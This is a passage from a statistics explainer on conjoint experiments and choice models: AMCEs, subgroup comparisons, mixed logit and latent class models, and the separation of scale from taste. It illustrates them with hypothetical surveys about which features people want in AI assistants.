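Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the AMCE is the wrong quantity for studying preferences, even when the profiles are realistic. The AMCE measures how an attribute affects a profile's chance of being chosen over a particular set of competing profiles. That effect depends partly on which profiles are in the set, and Ganter calls this part a *compositional effect*.

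Suppose an assistant may delete conversations at once, keep them for 30 days or keep them forever, and everyone always picks the assistant with the shorter storage time. Switching from 30 days to immediate deletion turns a loss into a tie against a competitor that deletes at once, and a tie into a win against one that keeps conversations for 30 days. It gains nothing against one that keeps them forever, because the assistant already wins. The AMCE of the switch is therefore 50 points times the share of competitors that do not keep conversations forever. It is 33 points if the three policies are equally common, 5 if 90% of competitors keep everything, and 45 if only 10% do, even though people's preferences are the same in all three cases.

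The number of levels matters for the same reason. Ganter proves that when an attribute's K levels are equally common, none of its AMCEs can exceed 1 − 1/K. The ceiling is 50 percentage points for an attribute with two levels and 75 for one with four. If a chart shows both attributes' effects on one axis, readers are likely to compare them, even though the design allows larger effects for the attribute with four levels.

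Ganter instead proposes the *average component preference*, which uses only choices between profiles that differ on the attribute in question. For each pair of levels, the analyst finds how often people choose a profile with one level over a profile with the other, then subtracts 50 percentage points. A level's average component preference is the weighted average of these figures across the alternatives to it, with weights set by the researcher. In the example, immediate deletion scores +50 points regardless of how many competitors keep conversations forever.

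Bansak and colleagues correctly reply that this measure also averages over people and over the other attributes, so it mixes direction and intensity just as the AMCE does. When an attribute has two levels and the computer draws the profiles independently, the two measures are equal. The average component preference of memory is also +6.25 points when all eight assistants are equally common, and falls to −13.7 when links and opinions become standard. Ganter's measure removes the influence of how common an attribute's own levels are, but everything else in the table still affects it.

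It also has a limit that Ganter acknowledges. Many experiments rule out odd combinations, such as a doctor without a degree, so researchers can estimate preferences about some occupations only among profiles with a degree. To compare the importance of occupation with that of other attributes, they must then restrict the whole comparison to those profiles. In an experiment on immigrants to the United States, gender at first seemed to matter least of all the attributes. Among profiles with a degree, its importance was no longer distinguishable from that of occupation on one of Ganter's two measures.

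The technical dispute reflects a disagreement about what researchers want to know. Ganter classified 61 articles that used forced-choice conjoint experiments and found that 52 asked about preferences, nine asked about both preferences and the outcome of a selection process, and none asked only about the outcome. Bansak and colleagues reviewed 82 articles about voting in general and found that 87% studied vote shares or individual votes. The two reviews cover different literatures and don't contradict each other. But a survey about which values an AI system should have is meant to measure preferences, so Ganter's warning applies to it more than the defence based on vote shares does.

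### Comparing groups of people

Researchers often want to know whether two groups disagree. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2020), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, showed that comparing the groups' AMCEs can suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist or hide a real one, depending on which reference level the researchers choose.

In a hypothetical study, patients and doctors choose between medical AI systems. Each system decides on treatment by itself, advises a doctor, or leaves the decision entirely to the doctor. The table gives invented marginal means, then the difference between the two groups' AMCEs under each of two reference levels.

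| | Patients | Doctors | Difference in marginal means | Difference in AMCEs, reference "AI decides" | Difference in AMCEs, reference "doctor decides" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides | 40% | 30% | −10 | (reference) | −20 |
| AI advises a doctor | 55% | 55% | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Doctor decides | 55% | 65% | +10 | +20 | (reference) |

Both groups choose systems that advise a doctor 55% of the time. Measured from "AI decides", however, the AMCE of advice is 15 points for patients and 25 for doctors, which looks as if doctors were keener on it. Measured from "doctor decides", it is 0 for patients and −10 for doctors, which looks as if they were less keen. Every one of these AMCEs is correct for its own group. The trouble begins with the subtraction, because

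difference in AMCEs = difference in marginal means at the level − difference in marginal means at the reference

so any disagreement about the reference level turns up, with the opposite sign, in the comparison for every other level. With only two levels, a change of reference merely reverses the sign. With more, it can change the size and statistical significance of a difference as well.

Leeper and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' marginal means directly. They also suggest a single test of whether the groups differ on any level of an attribute, which gives the same result whichever level is chosen as the reference.

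Marginal means still depend on which options the experiment shows. If respondents must choose one of two systems, an attribute's marginal means average 50% when weighted by how often each level appears, so one group cannot appear more favourable than another to all three arrangements. Marginal means also don't separate the direction of a group's preferences from their intensity.

### What goes into the table

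Peterson ran an experiment in which 1,059 respondents always saw each candidate's party, plus one, three, five, seven or nine other facts picked at random. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that belonging to the respondent's own party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 62 percentage points when each of the other facts appeared a fifth of the time, but by 38 points when each appeared four-fifths of the time.

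Positions on abortion and government spending accounted for about 18 points of the 24-point drop, while a candidate's age made little difference. People who don't know a candidate's policies apparently guess them from the party, and rely on the party less once they can read the policies. When a table leaves out policies, the measured effect of party therefore includes some of the effect of those policies. If a survey described AI assistants only by price and developer, people would probably use the developer's name to guess how each assistant handles their data, and adding a row on privacy would reduce the name's effect.

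An attribute that never varies has no AMCE, so if every assistant in an experiment is equally truthful, the results cannot show how much people value truthfulness. A table with five rows on privacy and one on accuracy may also lead people to think mainly about privacy. Researchers can check for this by varying which rows appear, as Peterson did.

The results also depend on the range of levels shown. Zou's survey implies utility weights of 0.46 for no human review and −0.041 for each dollar of monthly price. If prices differed by at most $5, price could shift utility by about 0.2 and would seem less important than human review. If they differed by $50, price could shift utility by about 2 and would seem more than four times as important. A wide price range also shrinks the other effects, because large price differences decide more of the choices. If assistants differ only in human review and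 price, ending human review raises an assistant's chance of being chosen by 11.3 percentage points when all assistants cost the same, but by 8.0 points when half of them cost $50 more. A statement such as "price matters more than privacy" therefore means little without the amounts being compared.

Drawing every attribute independently can also remove the trade-off that a policymaker faces. De la Cuesta and colleagues cite work by Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale, who note that ordinary conjoint experiments on public spending do not produce realistic budget trade-offs. A survey on AI could offer a system that is safer, more capable and cheaper than its competitor. People will choose it, but their choice won't show what they would give up for safety.

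### A target for systems that don't exist yet

Researchers can look up the voting records of members of Congress, but no comparable record exists for surveys about future AI systems. Researchers could use counts of current products' features as a target, but these may be out of date before the article appears and would leave out situations that have not yet arisen with any product.

When no natural target distribution exists, de la Cuesta and colleagues advise researchers to try several that are relevant to the question and report how the estimate changes. In the assistant example, the effect of memory could range from −20 to +6.25 points, depending on how common links and moral opinions become. A developer can see from this range that the sign of the effect depends on what other developers do. However, reweighting can cover only the levels that people saw. If the longest task in the survey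 took an hour, researchers can't use reweighting to learn what people think of an AI system that works unsupervised for months.

Even a perfect forecast of how often each situation will occur may give the wrong weights. Suppose 2% of an AI system's tasks are high-stakes. With the effects of autonomy assumed earlier (+20 points in low-stakes tasks and −30 in high-stakes ones), the average effect is 20 − 50 × 0.02 = +19 points, although most of the possible harm may lie in the high-stakes tasks. Weighting by frequency makes sense for predicting how many people will choose a product, but a developer deciding when the system must ask permission would do better to consider the two effects separately and write a different rule for each kind of task.

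When developers act on survey results, they can change the distribution of assistants that the results depend on. When all eight assistants are equally common, links, moral opinions and memory all have positive AMCEs, so a developer relying on these figures would add all three. But if competitors read the same survey and make links and moral opinions standard, the AMCE of memory becomes negative.

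## How do mixed logit and latent class models describe people who disagree?

Realistic options make an average more relevant, but it is still an average over people who may disagree. Suppose an AI assistant can comment on people's work with candour or with tact. For 60% of people, candour is worth 1 unit of utility more than tact, and for the other 40% it is worth 2 units less. By the logit formula, the first group chooses a candid assistant over a tactful one 73.1% of the time and the second group does so 11.9% of the time. The share of all choices that go to candour is

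0.6 × 73.1% + 0.4 × 11.9% = 48.6%

Nobody in this population is indifferent, and a majority prefers candour, but an analyst who fits one set of weights to everyone will get a utility difference of −0.05 and may report that the public doesn't mind either way.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can detect the split by asking each person the same question twice. Members of the first group pick the same option both times with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or 61%, and members of the second group do so with probability 79%. Overall, 68% of people repeat their choice, compared with 50% if everyone had a utility difference of −0.05.

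| | Candour twice | One of each | Tact twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided population | 32.6% | 32.0% | 35.4% |
| Everyone nearly indifferent | 23.7% | 50.0% | 26.4% |

Asking a million people this question once each would not reveal the division, whereas asking a hundred people twice probably would. Repeated choices by the same person are what make heterogeneity visible. (When other attributes vary, single choices also hold faint traces of it, but reading them requires great trust in the exact shape of the logit curve.)

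Two choices per person can show that people differ, but not how. A population split 50–50, in which one half picks candour 78.6% of the time and the other half 18.7%, would produce exactly the same first row. A third choice separates the two populations only slightly. In the original population, 27.4% of people pick candour exactly two of three times, compared with 24.1% in the evenly split one. Detecting this difference would take several hundred respondents.

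These models assume that a person's choices are independent of each other once their preferences are given. *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Greene and Hensher, 2002) calls this a "possibly strong assumption". Respondents who remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent would look more committed than they are.

### Mixed logit

A *mixed logit* gives each person their own utility weights and assumes that the weights follow some distribution across the population. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace it to two papers from 1980. Write β for a person's list of weights and L_t(β) for the ordinary logit probability of the option that the person chose in task t. If the person completes T tasks, the probability of the whole series of choices is

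P = ∫ L₁(β) × L₂(β) × … × L_T(β) × f(β) dβ

where f is the distribution of weights. The order of operations matters. The formula multiplies the probabilities of one person's choices first and averages over possible people afterwards, which is how it uses the fact that the same person made all the choices. If it averaged first, the two rows of the table above would look the same.

The analyst has to choose a family for f, such as the normal distribution, and estimate its mean and spread. The integral usually has no exact solution, so the computer approximates it with random draws. Suppose the current guess for the candour weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the first three draws are −1.5, 0.4 and 2.3. For someone who chose candour twice, the probability of making both choices is 0.03, 0.36 and 0.83 under the three draws, which averages 0.41. In *maximum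 simulated likelihood*, the computer calculates this average for every respondent with hundreds or thousands of draws, adds up the logarithms of the averages, and adjusts the mean and standard deviation until the total is as high as possible.

The draws also give an estimate of the individual's own weight. The analyst averages them, counting each in proportion to how well it explains the person's choices:

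(0.03 × −1.5 + 0.36 × 0.4 + 0.83 × 2.3) / (0.03 + 0.36 + 0.83) ≈ 1.6

With few choices per person, estimates of individual preferences stay close to the population mean, an effect called *shrinkage*. They are sensible guesses about individuals, but a chart of them understates how much people disagree.

Bayesian analysts fit much the same model and often call it *hierarchical Bayes*. Their usual algorithm draws weights for each respondent, given that person's choices and the current population distribution, then draws a new population distribution, given everyone's weights. After many rounds, the spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. *What Catches the Eye* (2026), a study of preferences about infographics, had 65 respondents with 12 tasks each, which it describes as enough to run the method but too few for precise individual weights. It also mentions variational Bayes,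 an approximation that runs up to 16 times faster with similar accuracy.

### The shape of the distribution

The distribution family chosen for f can affect who appears to disagree. A normal distribution always puts some people on each side of zero. Shen, Sakata and Hashimoto (2006), in *A Comparison between Latent Class Model and Mixed Logit Model*, used it for the weights that residents of northern Osaka gave to travel time. The weight on the minutes needed to reach a monorail station or bus stop had a mean of −0.058 and a standard deviation of 0.211. Taken literally, this means that 39% of residents would prefer a longer trip. Shen and colleagues defend positive weights by citing a commuter who enjoys a long drive to work, but it is hard to believe that two in five people feel this way about walking to a bus stop. More likely, residents varied widely in how much they disliked the walk,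 and a symmetric distribution wide enough to include those who disliked it most also had to extend above zero.

Analysts can avoid this by using a distribution that stays on one side of zero, such as the lognormal, when they are sure that everyone agrees on the direction. They can seldom be sure of that in a survey about values, because the direction is often what they are trying to find out.

The normal distribution would also get the majority wrong in the candour example. The one that matches the divided population's two-choice results has a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, which implies that 48% of people prefer candour. Even with unlimited choices per person, the fitted curve would have the true mean of −0.2 and the true standard deviation of 1.47, but would put 45% on the side of candour instead of 60%. A symmetric curve always puts the majority on the same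 side of zero as its mean, but here the minority's larger weights pull the mean to the minority's side. With that many choices, an analyst could instead count the people whose individual weights favour candour, because each person's own choices would outweigh the assumed curve, but real surveys are far too short for this.

### Latent classes

A *latent class model* replaces the continuous distribution with a small number of groups, each with its own weights. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which group. If class q contains a share π_q of the population and has weights β_q, the probability of a person's series of choices is

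P = Σ π_q × L₁(β_q) × L₂(β_q) × … × L_T(β_q)

summed over the classes. This is the mixed logit formula with a sum in place of the integral, and McFadden and Train treat latent classes as the special case in which the distribution has finitely many points. The shares can also depend on recorded characteristics, so that older people, for example, are more likely to belong to the class that prefers tact.

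One common way to fit the model is the *expectation-maximisation* algorithm. Suppose 1,000 people from the candour example each choose three times, and about 235 choose candour all three times, 274 twice, 206 once and 285 never. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. It starts from a guess, for instance that half of the people belong to class A, which picks candour 60% of the time, and half to class B, which picks it 40% of the time.
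2. In the expectation step, it works out how likely each person is to belong to class A. For someone who always chose candour, the probability is 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%. For the others it is 60%, 40% and 23%.
3. In the maximisation step, it divides people between the classes in these proportions, so that someone who always chose candour counts as 0.77 of a person in class A and 0.23 in class B. Re-estimating each class from its members gives class A 49% of the population and a 65% chance of picking candour. The chance for class B drops to 33%.
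4. It returns to the second step with the new figures, and stops when they no longer change.

After three rounds, the two classes pick candour 75% and 22% of the time. The class sizes take much longer to settle. The algorithm eventually estimates that 60% of people belong to a class that picks candour 73% of the time and 40% to a class that picks it 12% of the time. These rates correspond to utility differences of +1 and −2. When profiles have several attributes, the maximisation step fits a separate logit for each class, weighting each person's choices by the probability that the person belongs to that class.

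The algorithm never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but it can get stuck at a solution that is the best nearby but not overall, so analysts run it from many starting points. Greene and Hensher maximise the likelihood directly and also find that good starting values seem crucial.

The membership probabilities then estimate which class each person belongs to. If everyone makes two choices, a person who picks candour both times has a 98% chance of belonging to the class that prefers it. Someone who picks it once has a 74% chance, and averaging the two classes' weights in a 74:26 ratio gives that person a weight of 0.21. Nobody in the population has a weight near 0.21. The figure reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the person's class, but a reader could easily mistake it for a mild preference.

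### How many classes?

The analyst must also decide how many classes to fit. Adding a class always improves the fit to the data at hand, and the usual test for comparing a larger model with a smaller one is not valid here. Researchers therefore use criteria that penalise complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln(L) + k ln(N)

Here L is the likelihood, k the number of estimated quantities and N the sample size. The analyst fits models with two, three, four or more classes and prefers the one with the lowest BIC, unless a model with a similar number of classes is much easier to interpret. An extra class may not be worth reporting if it only separates strong supporters of candour from slightly stronger ones.

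The penalty can hide small minorities. If profiles have ten weights, one more class adds eleven quantities to the model. In a sample of 1,000 people, this raises the penalty by 76, so the new class has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 38. A faction of 3% would have 30 members, and each member's choices would have to contribute about 1.3 to that increase. In a sample of 300, the faction would have nine members, and each would have to contribute about 3.5, which is difficult with eight or ten choices per person. A published list of classes may therefore omit a small group because the survey was too small to justify a class for it. A mixed logit is no better at finding such a group, because it absorbs these people into the tail of its curve.

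It is also easy to read too much into the classes that do appear. Greene, in his *Discrete Choice Modeling* lectures (2014), describes them as a discrete approximation to a continuous distribution. If the taste for candour varied smoothly across the population, a latent class model would still divide people into two, three or four groups, and a report might name each one. Classes can also differ in scale because some respondents answer more carefully than others. In some recent models, the classes also follow different decision rules. Hancock and Hess (2021), in *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*, note that this often improves the fit substantially, but they are wary of concluding that people actually use different rules.

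### Adding a third assistant

The ordinary logit has another weakness that mixtures partly repair. Under the logit, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing options a and b is exp(u_a − u_b), whatever else is available. This property, called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, implies that a new option reduces the shares of all existing options by the same percentage, even if it closely resembles only one of them.

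The table shows what each model predicts for the population in the candour example if another company launches a second candid assistant just like the first.

| | Each candid assistant | Tactful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| After, with one set of weights for everyone | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| After, with two classes | 29.6% | 40.8% |
| After, if people treat the candid assistants as one option | 24.3% | 51.4% |

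A model with one set of weights predicts that the tactful assistant will lose a third of its customers to a second candid assistant, even though the new product offers them nothing new. With two classes, the model predicts that the second candid assistant will take most of its customers from the first, because the people who like candour were already there. The ratio between the two original assistants' shares of the whole population is therefore no longer constant.

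Independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within each class. Among people who prefer tact, adding a second candid assistant that is no better than the first lowers the tactful assistant's share from 88% to 79%. This happens because the model gives the second assistant its own independent draw of random noise, and so another chance for a candid assistant to be chosen. A mixed logit can reduce this effect by including a random term that all candid assistants share, so that someone drawn to one is also drawn to the other.

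A conjoint experiment with two profiles per task cannot test any of this, because respondents never see a third option. A simple logit may fit the results well and still predict choices poorly in a market with a dozen assistants.

### Can a mixed logit imitate any pattern of choices?

McFadden and Train proved a theorem that researchers often cite as a reason to use the mixed logit. It applies to any random utility model in which utility is a continuous function of the options' attributes, people's characteristics and some random terms, provided that these vary within bounded ranges, the number of options is limited, and ties have zero probability. For any such model and any margin of error, some mixed logit has choice probabilities within that margin of the model's, for every person and every set of options.

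The proof replaces the true utility function with a polynomial in the attributes whose coefficients vary randomly between people, and then adds Gumbel noise. The noise turns the model into a mixed logit and, if it is small enough, hardly changes anyone's choice.

McFadden and Train point out that the theorem does not specify which distribution to use or how many polynomial terms are needed. It also doesn't guarantee that data can identify the right mixed logit, even though one exists. They add that in simulations fairly simple mixtures, including latent class models with few classes, have captured quite complicated patterns. The theorem is further limited for research on disagreement because it concerns choice probabilities and not the weights behind them. In the candour example, two quite different populations gave the same two-choice results, so a model can match people's choices closely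 and still be wrong about how many of them are on each side.

The theorem also doesn't cover the mixed logits that people usually fit, which leave out the polynomial terms. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) gives an exact condition for a fixed list of options. In nearly all cases, a mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across different sets of those options only if the number of characteristics in the model is at least the number of options minus one.

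Suppose three assistants are blunt, balanced and tactful, and the analyst codes their tact as 0, 1 and 2. With a single weight on tact, the balanced assistant's value to each person is always exactly halfway between the values of the other two. The analyst can add a bonus or penalty for the balanced assistant that applies equally to everyone, but no distribution of the weight can then describe a population in which some people reliably like that assistant best and others reliably like it least. The model can describe such a population if the analyst adds a second characteristic, such as an indicator for "balanced", whose weight also varies between people.

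Eight assistants with three on-off features would need seven characteristics by this rule, while a standard conjoint model has three. Adding every interaction between the features brings the number to seven.

The paper uses data on DVD sales to show how a linear mixed logit can go wrong. With four options and two characteristics, the model could not closely approximate half of all possible rankings. In the paper's hypothetical example, a shop must stop selling product 1 or product 2. Buyers of product 1 would switch to the more profitable product 3, while buyers of product 2 would leave without buying anything. The linear mixed logit cannot produce much switching between products 1 and 3, so a shop relying on it may drop product 2 and lose a quarter of its customers.

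### Roads in New Zealand and monorails in Osaka

Greene and Hensher compared mixed logit and latent class models using the choices of 274 New Zealand drivers, each of whom chose 16 times between a two-lane road and two kinds of four-lane road. Shen and colleagues later made the same comparison using two surveys in Osaka about travel by monorail, car or bus. The table gives each model's log-likelihood. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

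| | People × choices | One set of weights | Mixed logit | Three latent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 274 × 16 | −4,095 | −3,595 | −3,533 |
| Northern Osaka | 467 × 8 | −2,853 | −2,321 | −1,955 |
| Eastern Osaka | 453 × 8 | −2,792 | −2,391 | −1,714 |

Both models fit much better than a single set of weights, which is good evidence that travellers differ. The latent class model fits best, but its lead is less meaningful because the mixed logits were heavily restricted. In New Zealand, the mixed logit let only the weights for travel time vary, but the latent classes differed most on road type. 32% of drivers strongly preferred a four-lane road with a median strip to a two-lane road (a difference of 3.1 units), while 41% slightly preferred the two-lane road. In northern Osaka, the mixed logit gave everyone a weight of −0.5 for environmental damage. The latent class model put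 the weight near −3.2 for 41% of people and found no clear effect among the other 59%.

The latent class model also had more parameters, 23 against 7 in the New Zealand comparison. The BIC, calculated from Greene and Hensher's figures, favors the latent class model by 34 points if N is the number of drivers, but favors mixed logit by 11 if N is the number of choices. Researchers use both conventions. Greene and Hensher considered the comparison inconclusive, which seems right. Shen and colleagues concluded that latent classes performed better in both of their surveys.

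The two models can fit about equally well and still produce different estimates and predictions. Greene and Hensher's mixed logit implies that drivers on two-lane roads would pay NZ$7.36 on average to save an hour. The three classes in their latent class model imply $3.39, $7.33 and $1.26, or about $3.60 on average. If travel on the two-lane road took 50% longer, the mixed logit predicts that the road's share would fall by 9 percentage points, while the latent class model predicts a fall of 3 points.

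Latent classes have an advantage when tastes are correlated. Members of a class share all their weights, so if the people who want candour also want privacy, the classes will show it. A mixed logit with independent weights treats the two tastes as unrelated. If half of the population wants each, the model implies that a quarter wants both, even if the two halves are the same people. The analyst can allow for correlations, but with ten weights this raises the number of estimated quantities from 20 to 65, compared with 32 for a model with three classes.

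For a survey about values, a latent class model is usually the better starting point, because its output is easy to read and it allows people to disagree about the direction of a preference as well as its size. A mixed logit with correlated weights is a useful check. If a claim such as "a third of people oppose this" holds under both models, it probably doesn't depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity* presents a hybrid in which weights also vary within each class. This hybrid can describe factions whose members differ, but it needs even more data.

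### Methods built for conjoint experiments

Political scientists have developed their own estimators for conjoint data, which differ mainly in the information they use to tell people apart.

Kirill Zhirkov's 2022 method estimates a separate marginal component effect for each respondent, using only that person's answers, instead of one AMCE for the whole sample. According to PoliSciData's *How to Recover Individual Preferences From Conjoint Experiments*, the method needs no assumptions beyond the standard ones, although Zhirkov recommends some changes to the tasks. He also shows how to account for the uncertainty in each estimate, which is large. Someone who completes ten paired tasks sees about ten profiles with a given feature and ten without it, so the standard error of that person's effect is about 22 percentage points. Even if nobody cared about the feature, about half of the respondents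 would appear to favour it and half to oppose it. These individual effects exaggerate disagreement unless the analyst allows for the noise, whereas the shrunken estimates from a mixed logit understate it.

Robinson and Duch (2023), in *How to detect heterogeneity in conjoint experiments*, use other respondents' answers to help estimate how attributes affect each person's choices. They define these effects at nested levels, from a single observation to a person to the whole sample, so that averaging the effects at one level gives those at the next. They estimate the effects with an ensemble of regression trees. A tree splits the data by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the respondent is over 50 or whether the profile includes human review, and predicts the share of profiles chosen in each final group. Adding up many small trees gives a flexible prediction. The analyst then switches one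 attribute for one respondent and records how the prediction changes. Trees can capture interactions that nobody specified in advance, but they separate people only by characteristics the survey recorded.

*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) adapts the latent class model. It reanalyses an experiment in which 1,407 Americans each looked at five pairs of immigrants and chose whom to admit. The immigrants varied on nine attributes, which allowed more than 1.4 million profiles. The original analysis compared subgroups of respondents in 13 separate ways, which tends to produce false positives and misses groups defined by several characteristics at once.

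Goplerud and colleagues instead fitted a logit for each class and predicted class membership from party, education, ethnicity, the local share of immigrants and a score for prejudice against Hispanic people. The full model has 315 weights per class, so they needed a penalty that merges levels with similar effects. They left out Hispanic respondents, who had no prejudice score, and people with missing data, which reduced the sample to 1,069.

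In the whole sample, an immigrant's country of origin had little effect, except that respondents were less likely to choose immigrants from Iraq. In the mixture model, most of this effect came from one class, which contained about a third of respondents or more. Its members tended to have high prejudice scores, less education and few immigrants living nearby. Country mattered much less in the other classes, but all the classes preferred immigrants with more education, work experience and a job contract.

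Goplerud and colleagues report models with two and three classes because the two predicted held-out choices equally well. The class that cares about country appears in both models, which makes it more believable. The exact figures are less trustworthy, because in simulations with 1,000 respondents and five tasks each, about the size of this experiment, the method's estimates varied noticeably more from sample to sample than its stated uncertainty implied.

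The neural network of Acharya and colleagues, which estimated that 83% of respondents preferred female candidates, also relies on respondents' recorded characteristics. To avoid fitting noise, they divide respondents into groups and predict each group's weights with a network trained on the other groups. They then use the remaining prediction errors to correct the average weights. This correction is essential for accurate error margins. In a simulation without it, intervals meant to contain the true average 95% of the time did so only 3% of the time.

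In the same simulation, Acharya and colleagues compared the network with older models. They generated choices for 14,818 respondents, each with five tasks and 28 weights, and measured how well each method's estimates of individual weights correlated with the true ones. The correlation was 0.48 for the network, 0.04 for a hierarchical Bayesian model and 0.001 for mixed logit, which had shrunk nearly everyone's weights to the average. These results are a reason for caution about estimating 28 weights from five choices. But the simulation favored the network, because the true weights came from a network fitted earlier. Every difference between people therefore followed from their recorded characteristics, and those are the only differences the network can detect.

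The result in the candour example could easily be reversed. If no recorded characteristic predicted who prefers candour, the network would estimate that nobody does, while a latent class model would estimate 60% from the repeated choices. *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024) describes the same limit in an earlier version of the approach.

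Some outside evidence suggests that the network learns real preferences. Acharya and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which 2,000 Americans compared tax plans, and estimated how much each person wanted the rich to pay higher rates than the poor. Of these people, 401 had also stated their ideal rates for both groups, which were not given to the network. Their estimated and stated preferences had a correlation of 0.43.

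The software for this method now includes a second stage that adjusts each person's weights to their own choices, much as a mixed logit does. *Estimands*, a chapter of its user guide, suggests at least five tasks per person for estimating what share of people prefer something, and at least eight for describing individuals. Both uses also require that the recorded characteristics explain much of the difference between people. The experiment behind the 83% figure had only three tasks per person, so the figure is shaky by this standard. The guide advises calculating such shares with and without the second stage, and reporting only population averages if the conclusion changes.

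## Can choices show how strongly people care?

A mixed logit or latent class model can show that people disagree, but the size of its weights is easy to misread. In the candour example, 60% of people had a weight of 1 in favour of candour and 40% had a weight of 2 against it. We know only that members of the second group choose more consistently, not that they care twice as much.

Choices can show *preference intensity*, which is how much candour matters to a person relative to the other attributes on offer, such as price. This differs from *strength of preference*, which is how much the person cares, in units that could be compared across people. Someone may value candour far more than price or privacy and still hardly mind which assistant they get.

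### The same choices from different utilities

Let d be the utility difference between two options and s the size of the noise in a person's choices. The logit formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s))

A person with d = 1 and s = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and so does a person with d = 2 and s = 2. If all of the second person's utilities are twice the first person's, the two will have the same probabilities in every possible choice task, so asking more questions can't tell them apart. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that utility has no units, so an analyst can multiply utility and noise by the same number without changing any prediction. Software therefore fixes the noise at a standard size and reports each weight divided by s. Choice modellers call 1/s the *scale*.

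As in McFadden's interpretation, this noise includes everything that affects a choice but is missing from the table. Someone who picks assistants by the developer's reputation will seem to choose almost at random in a survey about price and privacy, and their estimated weights on both will be small.

People can also choose consistently between two options without caring much about the difference. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements to an AI system's response. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so a logit model gives the two improvements about the same value.

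### Comparing groups

The table gives invented estimates for two age groups who chose between AI assistants.

| | Weight on privacy | Weight on each dollar of monthly price | Payment for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 1.0 | −0.10 | $10 |
| Younger people | 0.5 | −0.05 | $10 |

Older people's weights on privacy and price are both twice as large as younger people's. We would see this if both groups had the same preferences and younger people's answers contained twice as much noise, so the first column alone doesn't show that older people care twice as much about privacy.

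Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this in 1993. The analyst fits a separate logit to each group, then a joint model that gives the groups the same weights, except that all of one group's weights are multiplied by a single factor. If the joint model fits nearly as well, there is no evidence in the data that the groups make different trade-offs. Researchers often skip this step. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* cites a review which found that most published studies of differences in health preferences did not control for scale.

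The factor itself remains ambiguous. Younger people may answer less carefully, or they may care half as much about both privacy and price.

### Can a model separate scale from taste?

Scale can also vary between individuals. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model that gives each person their own weights and a scale factor that multiplies them. In all ten of their data sets, models with a scale factor scored better than the mixed logit on criteria that penalise complexity. The new model could describe both people who nearly always follow one attribute and people who choose almost at random. Many later researchers said that it separated differences in scale from differences in taste.

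Hess and Train reply that no model can do this. In their example, energy-efficiency programmes offer rebates and cheap loans to people choosing household appliances. People who like one incentive may also like the other, which raises the correlation between the weights they place on rebates and loans. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. People whose choices contain little noise will have large weights on both, which raises it. An analyst who estimates a correlation of 0.3 can't tell how much each of these effects contributed.

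A mixed logit with ten freely correlated weights has 45 correlations. The model of Fiebig and colleagues, in its usual form, replaces them with a single scale parameter, which captures anything that makes the weights grow and shrink together. A statistically significant estimate of that parameter therefore doesn't show that scale varies. Analysts can allow other correlations, but then only the assumed shapes of the distributions distinguish scale from taste. Latent class models with an added scale factor have the same problem.

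Hess and Train are right about this, because it follows from the algebra. The better fit is still useful for prediction, but the assumptions about correlation that fit best depend on the data. Hess and Train report that they differed across the ten data sets on which Keane and Wasi compared models in 2013.

### Money, risk and waiting time

Dividing one weight by another cancels the scale s, since both weights contain it. This is why both age groups in the table would pay $10 for privacy. If price is one of the attributes, the analyst can express the value of every other attribute in money.

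Some analysts estimate the distribution of these payments directly, and some of them believe this makes their models free of scale. Hess and Train point out that scale remains in the price weight, which shows how large the noise is in dollars. They also warn against letting the price weight follow a normal distribution, because some people's price weights would then be arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by them leaves the average payment undefined.

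Researchers can use waiting time in the same way, by asking how many extra seconds someone would wait for an answer from a more private assistant. They can also use risk, by offering a person a choice between their second-favourite assistant for certain and a gamble between their favourite and their least favourite. If the person is indifferent when the chance of getting the favourite is 90%, the second-favourite has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 (the least favourite) to 1 (the favourite), provided that the person weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

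Measuring preferences in gambles, waiting time or money does not by itself make welfare comparable between people. The gamble scores the worst assistant 0 and the best 1 for everyone, including people who barely care about the difference. An hour of waiting is a greater burden for a parent with two jobs than for someone with a free afternoon. For money, a common assumption is that utility grows with the logarithm of what a person has to spend. Under that assumption, paying $11 reduces the utility of someone with $1,000 a month by about ten times as much as it does for someone with $10,000.

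Differences in how much a dollar matters to people can reverse a decision. Suppose 90 people with incomes of $1,000 a month would each pay $3 to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, and ten people with incomes of $10,000 a month would each pay $40 to let reviewers in, because they expect a better product. The payments total $270 against $400, so reviewers are let in. If a dollar matters ten times as much to the 90 as to the ten, the comparison becomes 2,700 against 400, and reviewers are kept out. The survey can't supply that factor of ten, which is partly a moral judgment.

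### People who contradict themselves

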